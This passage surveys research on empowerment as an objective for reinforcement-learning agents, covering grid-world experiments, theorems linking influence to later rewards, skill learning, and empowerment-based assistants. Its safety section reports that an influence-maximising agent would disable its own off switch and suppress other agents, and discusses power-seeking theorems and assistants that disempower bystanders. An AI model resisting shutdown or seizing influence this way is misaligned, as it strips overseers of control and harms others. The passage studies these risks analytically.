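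Catenacci Volpi and Polani tested the idea in a 9-by-9 grid with some walls, where the agent slips sideways one time in five and loses a point per step until it reaches the goal. They used two-step scripts and the same $\mu$ in every cell. With $\mu = 0$, the agent has an average of 1.93 bits of empowerment, and its scripts fall short of the best possible return by an average of 1.78 points, a shortfall called regret. As $\mu$ rises, both averages fall towards zero. At $\mu = 128$, most cells have no empowerment left, but four still have about 0.4 bits because several scripts there do equally well.

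A goal therefore reduces an agent's influence more in some places than in others. In a larger maze with three rooms, goal-directed empowerment was lowest along the straight lines leading to the exits, because an agent directly in line with an exit has only one shortest route. An agent that has to go five cells north and five east can choose from 252 equally short routes.

The agent still needs a rule for choosing actions. Moving towards cells with higher goal-directed empowerment won't necessarily take it to the goal, because the measure counts acceptable options and gives no extra credit for using the best one. Catenacci Volpi and Polani therefore score each action by adding its immediate reward to the probing mixture's information and weighted reward in the next state. The agent takes the highest-scoring action. Because its behaviour is deterministic, the agent sends no directed information,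 but it preserves its potential influence.

In one experiment, the shortest route to the goal went through a narrow tunnel, and the route around it was much longer. With $\mu = 0.03$, the agent walked to the entrance and stopped. With $\mu = 0.04$, it stopped one cell inside, and with $\mu = 0.17$, it went through to the goal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani suggest that the agent is hedging by waiting where it could still pursue the current goal or a new one that might replace it.

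The agent may instead wait because of a flaw in its scoring rule. The value $Q$ assumes that the agent will act optimally as soon as the script ends, so waiting one more step at the entrance seems to lower $Q$ by just one point, which is equivalent to about 0.03 nats, or 0.04 bits. If empowerment inside the tunnel is lower by more than that, the agent waits. It makes the same calculation at the next step and waits again, so the total loss has no limit. The floor doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to scripts that the agent imagines, and an agent can satisfy it in every cell without ever reaching the goal.

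At higher weights the compromise looks more sensible. In a third grid, reaching one goal meant crossing a cell with a penalty of half a point, and reaching the other meant crossing cells where the agent often slipped. With $\mu = 10.2$ the agent crossed the slippery cells, as an agent maximising only reward would. With $\mu = 6.7$ it took the penalty to keep control of its movements. In both cases it first walked up the middle of the grid and delayed choosing between the goals for as long as it could.

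### Adding influence to the reward

A designer can also add the two objectives together and let the agent collect both as it acts. In 2019, *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* did this with the recursion

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \Bigl[\beta\, I(A; S' \mid s) + \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \Bigl(\alpha R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

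With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ this is the discounted recursion for directed information, and with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ it is the ordinary Bellman equation. The proof of convergence relies on the discount $\gamma$, which multiplies any error in the next values, so each round shrinks the largest error by at least that factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 22 rounds reduce it to less than a tenth of its initial size. Within each round, a Blahut–Arimoto-style inner loop finds the policy.

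This agent actually exerts its influence, which lowers its reward. At the reliable lamp, with $\alpha$ set to 2.20 times $\beta$, it presses "on" nine times in ten and "off" otherwise. The 90 percent row of the table above has the same probabilities, but there they described probing actions. An agent following Catenacci Volpi and Polani's rule would always press "on", because it has the same options whether the lamp is lit or not. An owner who wants both light and an agent that keeps its options open should prefer this second agent, which only imagines turning the lamp off.

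The 2019 work includes a second method that avoids this drawback. The agent first learns, without any reward, how much influence it can have in each state. It then receives that amount as a fixed bonus on top of the reward. In the lamp example, the bonus is the same in both states, so it doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Elsewhere, the bonus draws the agent towards states where it has more influence, but gives it no reason to act randomly once there.

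The researchers tried both methods on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with ten runs per task. Both learned faster at first than the other algorithms on three pendulum tasks. The first method also gave a four-legged robot a better start, and the second helped a hopping robot and a humanoid. But neither was consistently better than soft actor-critic, one of the best algorithms of the time. Soft actor-critic is a demanding comparison because it already rewards random actions, so the experiments tested whether it helps to reward only the randomness that has an effect. The paper's explanation for the mixed results is that a task may give high rewards in states where the agent has little influence, so that the two signals favour different actions.

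### When behaviour only looks goal-directed

Maximising empowerment sometimes leads to the same behaviour as maximising a reward, so the goal seems unnecessary. Catenacci Volpi and Polani cite agents that have kept pendulums, bicycles and underwater vehicles upright by maximising empowerment alone. A reward for staying upright would lead to the same balancing, so an observer who saw only that behaviour could not tell which of the two the agent was maximising.

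Potential empowerment doesn't depend on what the agent does, so once calculated, it is a fixed number for each state, like any other reward. In this respect, an agent that plans its way to the state with the highest value is pursuing a goal in the ordinary sense, although the goal comes from a formula and the designer may not have known what it would be.

Directed information can't be turned into a fixed reward in this way, because the credit for an action depends on how often the agent takes it. An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic policy that is as good as any other. An agent that maximises directed information does strictly better by randomising in the hub or at the lamp, so no fixed reward for states and actions can be its whole objective. The agent may still look purposeful for a while, for example when it heads straight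 for food because starving would end its choices.

Changing an agent's surroundings reveals more than watching it. Suppose an agent walks to a working lamp and stands beside it. Somebody then disconnects that lamp and installs a working one in another room, and the agent knows this.

| What the agent maximises | What it does next |
|---|---|
| Time in the first room | Stays where it is |
| Light | Walks to the new lamp and keeps pressing "on" |
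| Potential empowerment | Walks to the new lamp and stays within reach, perhaps without ever pressing a button |
| Directed information | Walks to the new lamp and presses both buttons in an unpredictable order |

If the owner's wishes change and they now want darkness, an agent that serves the owner starts to press "off". The two agents that maximise influence carry on as before, because neither objective mentions the owner. Their goal revelation is therefore zero for any goal the owner might have.

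## Does keeping options open prepare an agent for a later goal?

An agent that maximises its influence ignores its owner's wishes, but it may still be well placed to carry out a request the owner makes later. Salge and colleagues call this the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, and write that seeking empowerment should produce behaviour that is "beneficial for a range of goal-oriented behaviour". They did not regard the hypothesis as established, and asked in what situations seeking empowerment would help with a task specified later.

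The hypothesis combines three claims. States with high empowerment are central, meaning an agent can easily reach the rest of the world from them. A central state is a good place to be when a goal arrives. An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore do better at goals it doesn't yet know.

For years, the evidence for the link with centrality was a set of correlations in a few worlds, such as the 2005 maze and those in *On Preferred States of Agents* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008). Nobody knew how general the link was. The most direct test so far is by Ji and colleagues, whose proofs and counterexamples are relevant to all three claims.

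### Empowerment as a radius

Suppose an agent starts in state $s_0$, follows some policy, and stops at a random time that depends on the discount $\gamma$. Each policy gives a probability distribution over the states where the agent might stop, and $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$ is the set of all such distributions that the agent can produce from $s_0$.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a distribution $p$ from another distribution $q$ is

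$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s) \log_2 \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average extra surprise, in bits, of somebody who expects $q$ when the truth is $p$. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can change when $p$ and $q$ are swapped. If $p$ is a 90/10 coin and $q$ is a fair coin, the divergence is 0.531 bits, and swapping them makes it 0.737 bits.

Ji and colleagues prove that potential empowerment is the radius of the reachable set, measured with this divergence:

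$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{pot}}(s_0) = \min_{q} \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s_0)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q).$$

Suppose an observer must guess where the agent will stop before knowing its policy, and the agent then picks the policy that makes the guess as bad as possible. The best $q$ is the observer's safest guess, and the surprise that remains is the radius. Every skill in an optimal set lies exactly this far from the centre.

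For the lamp whose two buttons each work nine times in ten, the safest guess is that "on" and "off" are equally likely. Each button is then 0.531 bits away from the guess, which equals the lamp's capacity. If the observer instead gave "on" a 60 percent probability, the distance would fall to 0.33 bits for the "on" button but rise to 0.79 bits for the "off" button.

In the corridor of three cells, with $\gamma = 0.5$, an agent in the middle has a radius of 0.585 bits. The safest guess is that it will stop in the middle with probability 2/3 and at each end with probability 1/6. Staying, going left and going right are equally far from this guess. From either end, the radius is only 0.392 bits, because the agent will often stop before it reaches the other end.

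The theorem holds with or without noise, and in continuous worlds too. It follows almost directly from a standard result about channel capacity, and it uses "central" in an unusual sense. The most empowered state is the one with the *largest* radius, where the radius measures how different the agent's possible futures are from one another. The centre of a city is instead the place with the *smallest* radius, because the radius there is the distance to the furthest address. In a small grid, the same states are usually central in both senses, since an agent in the middle can reach more places before it stops. The theorem does not show that this is true everywhere, so the correlation with average distance remains an observation about particular worlds.

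### Trials, keys and doorways

The same quantity also has a meaning in terms of time. Suppose the agent makes repeated trials from $s_0$, and in each trial it carries out one skill until the random stopping time. Let $H(s_+)$ be the number of trials until one ends in $s_+$ if the agent draws a new skill each time, and $H(s_+ \mid z)$ the number if it always uses skill $z$. Then

$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{pot}}(s_0) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{\mathbb{E}[H(s_+)]}{\mathbb{E}[H(s_+ \mid z)]}\right].$$

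If an agent has eight skills that each reliably end in a different room, and it picks skills at random, it needs eight trials on average to end in a given room. If it commits to the right skill, it needs one. The ratio is 8, and its base-2 logarithm is the agent's empowerment, 3 bits. Empowerment therefore measures how much committing to a skill reduces the number of trials, each of which starts again from $s_0$, rather than the number of steps.

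This version doesn't work in a continuous world, where the chance of hitting one exact state is usually zero. Ji and colleagues define a similar version in which each trial starts where the last one stopped and a measure of temporal distance replaces the count of trials. In their small grids, the two versions gave closely matching maps.

Their grid with a key shows what counts as central under the definition. The centre square lies halfway between the agent's starting square and the key, so an agent drawn to the physical centre would have stopped there instead of fetching the key first. Being at the centre with the key is a different state from being there without it, and having the key gives the agent more choice.

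Another experiment used two eight-by-eight grids, each divided by a wall with one opening. The opening was in the middle of the wall in one grid and in a corner in the other.

| Discount | Average steps before stopping | Highest empowerment, opening in the middle | Highest empowerment, opening in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | At the opening | In the centre of each side |
| 0.95 | 19 | At the opening | At the opening |

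An agent in a doorway can quickly get to either side, so its choice of skill strongly affects where it ends up. But the agent has to look far enough ahead for the other side to count. Ji and colleagues say their formula about trials shows that bottlenecks have high empowerment, but the formula applies equally to every state. The evidence about bottlenecks therefore comes from these grids, and the corner opening at a discount of 0.5 is an exception.

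### How much a choice is worth

Being central is useful only if it helps the agent collect reward. Alexander Turner and others had already shown that, under certain symmetries, optimal agents prefer actions that leave many options open. Ji and colleagues instead ask how much reward an agent can expect if it learns its goal while in $s_0$ and then picks the best of its skills.

They draw the reward of each state at random from a bell curve centred on zero, independently of the other states. Good and bad rewards are equally likely everywhere, so an agent with no choice would get zero on average. Whatever it gets above zero is the benefit of being able to choose:

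$$J(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_r\Bigl[\max_z\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(S_+) \mid s_0, z\bigr]\Bigr] \;\ge\; \frac{I(Z; S_+ \mid s_0)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

The constant $c$ is the largest value of $\ln(1+x)/\sqrt{x}$, about 0.80, so the denominator is about 2.02. The information is measured in nats, and a bit is 0.693 nats. Each bit of influence therefore guarantees an average reward of at least 0.34 points.

In the hub example, the agent can enter any of four rooms, and we count only the time after it has entered one. Its choice of room carries 2 bits, or 1.386 nats, so the theorem guarantees $1.386 / 2.02$, or 0.69 points. The theorem sets the variance of the rewards equal to the number of states, which is 4 here, so each room's reward has a standard deviation of 2. The best of four such rewards averages 2.06 points, about three times the guaranteed amount.

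The guarantee is so cautious because its proof counts only the benefit of choosing between two alternatives, however many the agent has. For any given skill, the best skill must do at least as well as the better of that skill and the average over all skills. The expected value of the better one depends on how much the two differ, and the rest of the proof shows that a set of skills can carry a lot of information only if some of them differ substantially from the average. With 100 rooms, the theorem guarantees 2.3 points, while the agent would average about 25. Ji and colleagues' own simulations show the same widening gap, and also show that the guarantee becomes tighter as the agent's control becomes more reliable.

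The variance equals the number of states so that splitting every room into two identical halves doesn't change the agent's prospects. But if rewards stay the same size however many states there are, the guarantee is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of states. With 10,000 states and rewards that have a standard deviation of 1, one bit guarantees only 0.003 points.

Even so, this is the first general result connecting potential empowerment to rewards the agent has not seen. It assumes the agent knows the reward as soon as it arrives and can tell immediately which skill is best. An agent that had to learn this by trial and error would get less reward.

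### When the more empowered state is worse

A guaranteed minimum doesn't determine which of two states is better. An agent that can shift twice as much probability towards a good outcome gains twice as much reward, but information doesn't scale this way. The table compares a lamp with perfectly reliable buttons to two worse lamps.

| How often the buttons work | Information (bits) | Benefit of choosing, compared with a perfect lamp |
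|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 100 percent |
| 90 percent of the time | 0.531 | 80 percent |
| 60 percent of the time | 0.029 | 20 percent |

When an agent's actions are unreliable, they lose most of the information they carry but a much smaller share of their value for a later goal. A state with several unreliable options can therefore be worth more than a state with a few reliable ones, even if the first state has less empowerment.

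Ji and colleagues illustrate this with two starting states. From the first, the agent can choose either of two end states and always reaches the one it chooses. From the second, it can aim for any of three end states and reaches its target 23 times in 30, with the misses split evenly between the other two. The first starting state has more empowerment, but they calculate that the second allows more reward.

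The counterexample's numbers depend on the scale of the rewards, however. It uses a reward variance of 2 for the starting state with two end states and 3 for the one with three. If both starting states are in the same world, the rewards should have the same variance, which makes the one with two end states slightly better. The counterexample works again if the agent hits its target 80 percent of the time instead of 77.

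| Starting state | Empowerment (bits) | Average reward, separate scales | Average reward, standard deviation of 1 for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two end states, always hits | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.564 |
| Three end states, hits 77 percent | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.550 |
| Three end states, hits 80 percent | 0.66 | 1.03 | 0.592 |

So Ji and colleagues' conclusion is correct, although their example needs a small fix. The most empowered state may not be the best place for an agent to wait, even when all states are equally likely to be rewarded.

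### Differences too small to matter

In a continuous world, the benefit can almost disappear. Suppose a robot arm can go straight to any of 1,024 positions and stay there. With a discount of 0.99, its choice carries 9.9 bits. If all these positions are within a millimetre of the same point, and the reward changes by at most one point per metre, the best position can be at most 0.002 points better than the worst. If a robot can only choose between two rooms ten metres apart, its choice carries less than 1 bit but could be worth almost 10 points.

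Ji and colleagues prove that this can happen at any scale. The number of positions can grow without limit inside an arbitrarily small region, so empowerment is unbounded while the benefit stays close to zero. The earlier theorem doesn't apply because it gives every state an independent reward, even when two positions are almost identical, whereas most rewards that people care about change smoothly from place to place.

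Methods for continuous worlds add noise, which would stop the arm from getting credit for tiny differences, but only if the designer knows which differences are too small to matter. A millimetre doesn't matter for carrying boxes but may matter a lot for repairing watches, so the designer needs some knowledge of the later goals to choose a suitable noise level.

### Goals the agent has little control over

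Some states are also more likely to matter than others. If the agent's future goals concern only the three end states in the earlier example, the two-way start is useless to it. But that start may have the higher empowerment, and if it does, an agent that seeks empowerment will still go there.

Ji and colleagues extend their theorem to uneven rewards, where the guarantee shrinks in proportion to the square root of the smallest variance in any direction. A direction is a way the rewards of different states can vary together. If the variance in one direction is a hundredth of what it is in the standard case, the guarantee is a tenth as large, even if the agent's skills have nothing to do with that direction. If the rewards don't vary at all in some direction, the guarantee is zero.

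In the worst case, the actual benefit is zero too. A traveller who must fly to one of 1,024 cities has a choice of 10 bits, but if all the traveller will ever care about is something every city has equally, no choice is better than any other. Ji and colleagues prove that such rewards exist for any number of options, and that they need not be smaller overall.

The same preference for what can be controlled affects what an agent learns to notice. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that agents trained to maximise empowerment learn internal descriptions of the world that leave out features irrelevant to control. These descriptions improved performance on later tasks, especially when the observations were noisy or distracting. Leaving out such features helps an agent whose tasks concern things it can move, but it could hurt one that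 later has to obey a traffic light, which it can't influence.

### What a set of skills can guarantee

To prepare for a later goal, an agent needs skills it can use when the goal arrives, as well as a good place to wait. Skills that maximise mutual information are obvious candidates. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) shows what these skills can and cannot do.

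In a finite world, the set of state distributions an agent can reach is a shape with flat sides and corners. Expected reward is linear in the distribution, so for any reward that depends only on the state, at least one corner is optimal. Every corner is also optimal for some reward. Skills that maximise mutual information always lie at corners, so each skill is optimal for some goal.

These skills fall far short of including the best response to every goal. There are at most as many distinct skills as states, except in special cases where many corners are equally far from the centre. There can be as many corners as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions, that allows about a million corners but at most 10 distinct skills. Giving the agent more labels doesn't help, because the extra ones duplicate existing skills. In one world with three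 states, the best set has only two skills.

An agent that only picks its best skill will therefore often do worse than the best policy. The agent in Ji and colleagues' theorem adapts this way, so their guarantee sets a minimum on the performance of a method that can miss a lot of reward.

Eysenbach and colleagues also prove a positive result, which concerns the average of the skills. Suppose the agent starts from a distribution $\rho$ over states, learns the reward $r$, and moves to a new distribution $\rho^*$. It pays for the reward it still misses and for how far it has moved:

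$$\min_{\rho} \max_{r} \min_{\rho^*} \Bigl[\text{missed reward}(\rho^*, r) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho)\Bigr] = \max I(S; Z).$$

The average distribution of the skills is the best starting point against the worst possible reward, and the agent can produce it by choosing a skill at random. If the lamp's buttons are perfectly reliable, this keeps the lamp on half the time. Adapting to whichever state the owner wants then takes at most 1 bit.

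The theorem gives the best way to prepare in a given starting state, but it can't be used to decide which state to prepare in. The right side of the equation is a worst-case penalty, which rises with potential empowerment, so the result doesn't support seeking empowerment. An agent whose buttons do nothing has no penalty, because it has nothing better to change to.

It also relies on an unusually powerful form of learning, in which the agent adjusts its distribution over states directly, without having to learn which changes in its behaviour would produce the new distribution. Eysenbach and colleagues themselves call this "somewhat unrealistic". In *Task Adaptation from Skills*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) object that most practical methods start from one of the learned skills, not from their average. They measure how much adaptation is needed to get from the nearest skill to the best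 policy, for the task that requires the most.

By this standard, maximising mutual information isn't enough. Several sets of skills can reach the same maximum, and some contain two skills that do almost the same thing. Yang and colleagues propose also measuring how much information the states give about whether the agent is using its least recognisable skill. They show that raising this number can make adapting easier, under assumptions they expect to hold in large worlds. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) had already found that the skill-learning methods of the time covered the available states poorly.

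Yang and colleagues also suggest replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. One of their methods could in theory find every corner. The Wasserstein distance would also help with the robot arm, because positions within a millimetre of each other are close together by this measure. By a standard theorem, the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the largest difference in expected reward between them, for rewards that change by at most one point per unit of distance. It therefore measures the differences that matter for smooth rewards, which a measure in bits does not. Its drawback is that somebody has to choose how to define distance.

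### Which part of the hypothesis survives

Salge and colleagues' hypothesis refers only to "a range" of goals, and this weak form holds in worlds with finitely many states. If any state might be rewarded and the agent has some influence over where it ends up, being able to choose has value, and a theorem by Ji and colleagues gives a minimum for that value. The stronger claim, that the most empowered state is the best place to wait for a goal, is not true in general.

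Keeping options open can still be a good rule of thumb when goals are spread evenly. In the corridor, an agent that is equally likely to have to go to any of the three cells walks 0.67 steps on average from the middle and 1 from an end. But if the goal is the left end nine times in ten, and otherwise one of the other two cells with equal probability, the agent should wait at the left end. It then walks 0.15 steps on average, compared with 0.95 from the middle. Each cell's empowerment is the same in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the goals.

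Most of the experimental support comes from the favourable case, in which every goal counts equally. Schneider and colleagues found that seeking empowerment helped simple learning algorithms, but they tested every possible goal cell in a grid and weighted them equally. The firehouse maps also gave every block the same weight. These results don't show how well the method would work if some goals mattered more than others, as they would if most fires broke out in one district.

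A designer who knows something about the likely goals can use that knowledge without specifying a goal. For example, the designer can measure the agent's influence only over the ball, or only over the contents of an inventory, on the assumption that future goals will involve those things.

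## Safety: an agent that seeks influence, and an agent that protects a human's

Limiting the measure to a ball or an inventory changes what the agent tries to control, but switching the agent off still leaves it with no influence, just as death does.

Suppose an agent stands beside a lamp with two reliable buttons and sends one bit per step. With a discount of 0.98, its expected discounted total is 50 bits, but this falls to 14.5 bits if its owner has a 5 percent chance of switching it off at each step. If the agent can spend a step disabling the off switch, the policy formula for maximising directed information makes it do so on the first step with probability 0.81. With a discount of 0.9, the probability falls to 0.32 per step, but in nine cases out of ten the agent still disables the switch before the owner uses it. The agent therefore has a reason to resist shutdown even without a set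 goal. An agent that seeks potential empowerment has the same incentive if it looks far enough ahead.

Anything other people do that the agent can't predict adds noise to its channel, so the agent can send more information by keeping them still or out of the way. This happened in the experiment with joined pendulums, where the stronger agent held the other's pendulum down.

### Why most goals favour staying on

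Agents with ordinary goals often have a similar incentive. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a theorem about this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, for finite-state Markov decision processes. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a hallway that leads to three rooms, and can stay in whichever room it picks. If it maximises its average reward over a very long time, only its final state matters. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of these and one of the rooms does in the other 18, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in three quarters of cases.

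The general result depends on a symmetry. The futures available after one action must include a copy of those available after the other, once we relabel the states. In the example, staying in a room forever is a copy of staying off forever. Any reward function that favours the smaller set then has a shuffled version that favours the larger set. In the theorem, "most reward functions" means that at least as many shuffled versions favour the larger set as the smaller. If the agent had to keep moving between the rooms, the copy would be missing and this argument would not apply.

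Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the average reward that an optimal agent could collect from a state:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_r\bigl[V_r^*(s) - r(s)\bigr].$$

Here $V_r^*(s)$ is the best possible return from state $s$ for the reward function $r$. The formula subtracts the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence, and rescales the rest. POWER is closely related to the benefit of choosing, for which Ji and colleagues derive a lower bound using empowerment. The table compares POWER with empowerment for an agent that can go straight to any of several final states, whose rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

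| Final states to choose from | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.800 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.9990 |
| 2,000 | 10.97 | 0.9995 |

Doubling an agent's options from 1,000 to 2,000 adds almost nothing to its POWER, because the best of 1,000 rewards is already close to the maximum. It adds a full bit to empowerment, as much as going from one option to two. An agent that maximises influence therefore still has a reason to look for more options when an agent with an ordinary goal would have nearly all it could use. The exceptions in the theorem also don't apply to an agent that maximises influence. Some reward functions make shutdown the best outcome, and a reward distribution that favours the off state gives that state the most POWER, but an off state always has zero empowerment.

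An action that leads to more POWER isn't always optimal for more reward functions. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 0.75 and another to 0.67, but the first is optimal for a third of random reward functions and the second for two thirds. This can happen if the first action leads towards three final states and the second reaches two of them sooner.

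### From theorems to trained systems

The theorem concerns optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave the policies that real systems learn to future work. Designers also pick a reward for a purpose rather than by shuffling, so a result that holds for most shuffled versions of a reward is weak evidence about the one they picked.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that arguments about dangerous AI often conflate: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He thinks the usual arguments, including the theorem by Turner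 and colleagues, don't establish the third claim.

He also tested a current system, the language model GPT-4o. He told it that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a bad plan when someone describes it, but a reply in a conversation is weak evidence of how a system will act during a long task. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds more truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, and argues that the idea will predict behaviour better if agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

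Thorstad distinguishes between power being useful to an agent and the agent actually pursuing it. This offers little reassurance about an agent that maximises its own influence, because power is that agent's objective. His bank example also relies on other values that hold a person back, and a pure influence maximiser has none. How far the agent would go is still an open question, and depends on its abilities, its time horizon and the variables its designer chose to measure.

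### Maximising somebody else's influence

The same measure can instead reward an assistant for a person's influence. In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe this proposal as combining three rules of thumb, one of which is to keep the human's empowerment high. In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton designed a computer-game companion that combined its own empowerment, the player's empowerment, and the capacity of the channel between companion and player.

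Later work reduced the computation needed. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) added the human's empowerment to an assistant's reward. It estimated empowerment by simulating random futures and measuring the diversity of the final states, instead of calculating the channel capacity. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2022) likewise rewarded an assistant for the range of states another agent could reach. In a small grid world, their assistant opened doors for the other agent and got out of its way, without any information about the other agent's reward. But when the horizon was too short, the assistant blocked the other agent from entering a tunnel that offered few options but led to a large reward.

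Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) switched to effective empowerment and trained neural networks to estimate it by contrasting the futures that follow different actions. Most of this work used grid worlds and simple games.

### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. Such assistants often write a long block, guess wrong about what the programmer intended, and leave the programmer to fix the code. The new assistant, Empower, learns to complete only the predictable part and then stop.

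To prepare the training data, the researchers cut a finished program at a random point. A language model that can't see the programming problem then estimates the probability of each remaining token (a word or part of a word). The training example is the longest continuation whose total probability stays above $2^{-\eta}$. With $\eta = 0.32$ this threshold is 80 percent, and with $\eta = 4$ it is about 6 percent.

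The method is linked to empowerment because a token's entropy limits how much information it can carry about the text that follows. A predictable token has low entropy, so the programmer loses little influence if the assistant writes it. But an unpredictable token may also carry little information. For example, a variable's name may be hard to predict yet make no difference to what the program does. The method doesn't measure how much the programmer's later choices affect the result.

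In simulations, a second language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. The simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192 percent higher with the assistant than with one trained on the same programs without the stopping rule. The model that played the programmer had also written the training programs, which may have made its text unusually easy to predict. Empower still solved more problems than the baselines when a different model played the programmer.

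Ellis and colleagues then ran a study with 18 people. Each participant spent 15 minutes with Empower and 15 with an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, in random order and without knowing which was which.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would prefer to use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
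| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants preferred Empower, the assistant that interrupted less, and they probably accepted fewer suggestions from it in total, about 17 compared with 21. This fits the aim of leaving decisions to the person. But Empower's suggestions were also about half as long, so we can't tell from this study how much of the benefit came from stopping at the right place and how much from being brief. The simulations are better evidence because they included baselines limited to 10 tokens.

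### Could empowerment stand in for human values?

The most ambitious version of this idea is to have an AI maximise human empowerment instead of learning what people value. The argument is that people want different things and change their minds, but health, money, knowledge and freedom help with nearly all of their goals. An AI that increased these would not need a detailed model of anyone's values, and it would not lock in a mistaken one. It would be helpful for the same reason that a selfish AI is worrying, which is that power is useful for most goals.

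The obvious objection is that people sometimes give up options to get things they want for their own sake. Somebody who has a child or spends their savings on a long-planned trip can do fewer other things afterwards. An assistant that maximised their empowerment would treat this as a loss and might steer them away from it. Supporters concede that sexual attraction and love are partly exceptions, but these are among the things people would be least willing to trade for more options.

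Another difficulty is that capacity assumes the person knows how to use the channel. Someone at the keypad of a locked safe has one bit of influence over whether it opens, even if they don't know the code, because some code opens it. An assistant that maximises the person's capacity therefore has no reason to tell them the code.

The similarity between the selfish and helpful designs also makes mistakes dangerous. If the designs differ mainly in whose actions go into the formula, mistaking one party's actions for the other's could turn one design into the other. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could train an assistant to empower itself, which would produce a general power-seeking agent.

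### The toggle board and the scrambled interface

Even if a person's goals are simple and they know exactly what to do, the measure can favour the wrong kind of help. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with the hub and its four rooms. The person wants to be in one of the rooms and has three steps to get there. There is also a board with seven switches, which are irrelevant to every goal. The assistant can make either the doors or the switches respond, but not both.

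| What responds to the person | Empowerment over whole paths (bits) | Final states within reach | Goals the person can attain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switches | 9 | 64 | None of the 4 |
| The doors | 3.70 | 5 | All 4 |

At each of three steps, the person can flip any of the board's seven switches or wait, which allows $8^3$, or 512, paths. The doors allow only 13. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment therefore turns on the board and locks the doors. Counting only final states gives the same preference, with 6 bits for the board and 2.32 for the doors. The gap widens with more time, and over ten steps the board offers 30 bits of path empowerment and the doors 5.36. The example is artificial, but many real devices have far more settings than their owners need.

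The researchers also consider rewarding an assistant for goal revelation, which is how much an observer can learn from the outcomes about what the person wanted. For example, an interface might deliver the intended one of two goals 90 percent of the time and otherwise fail in the same way for both. Swapping the connections, so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, leaves revelation at 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer the goal equally well. But the person's success rate drops from 90 percent to zero.

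Reddy, Levine and Dragan had noticed a similar problem in 2022. Shuffling the keys of an assistive interface doesn't change how much information a person's commands give about the results. They assumed that people give noisier commands when an interface confuses them, so they rewarded the assistant when commands depended clearly on the situation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prefer to measure directly whether people get what they want, which requires no assumption about noise.

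### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant can also empower its user by taking influence from someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five-by-five grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and bystander walked towards goals that moved each time they were reached, and boxes could block their way. The paper counted the bystander as disempowered if their effective empowerment, measured three steps ahead, was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

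They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table shows how often each kind of assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
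| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the assistant left the bystander there because the user never needed to go to that corner.

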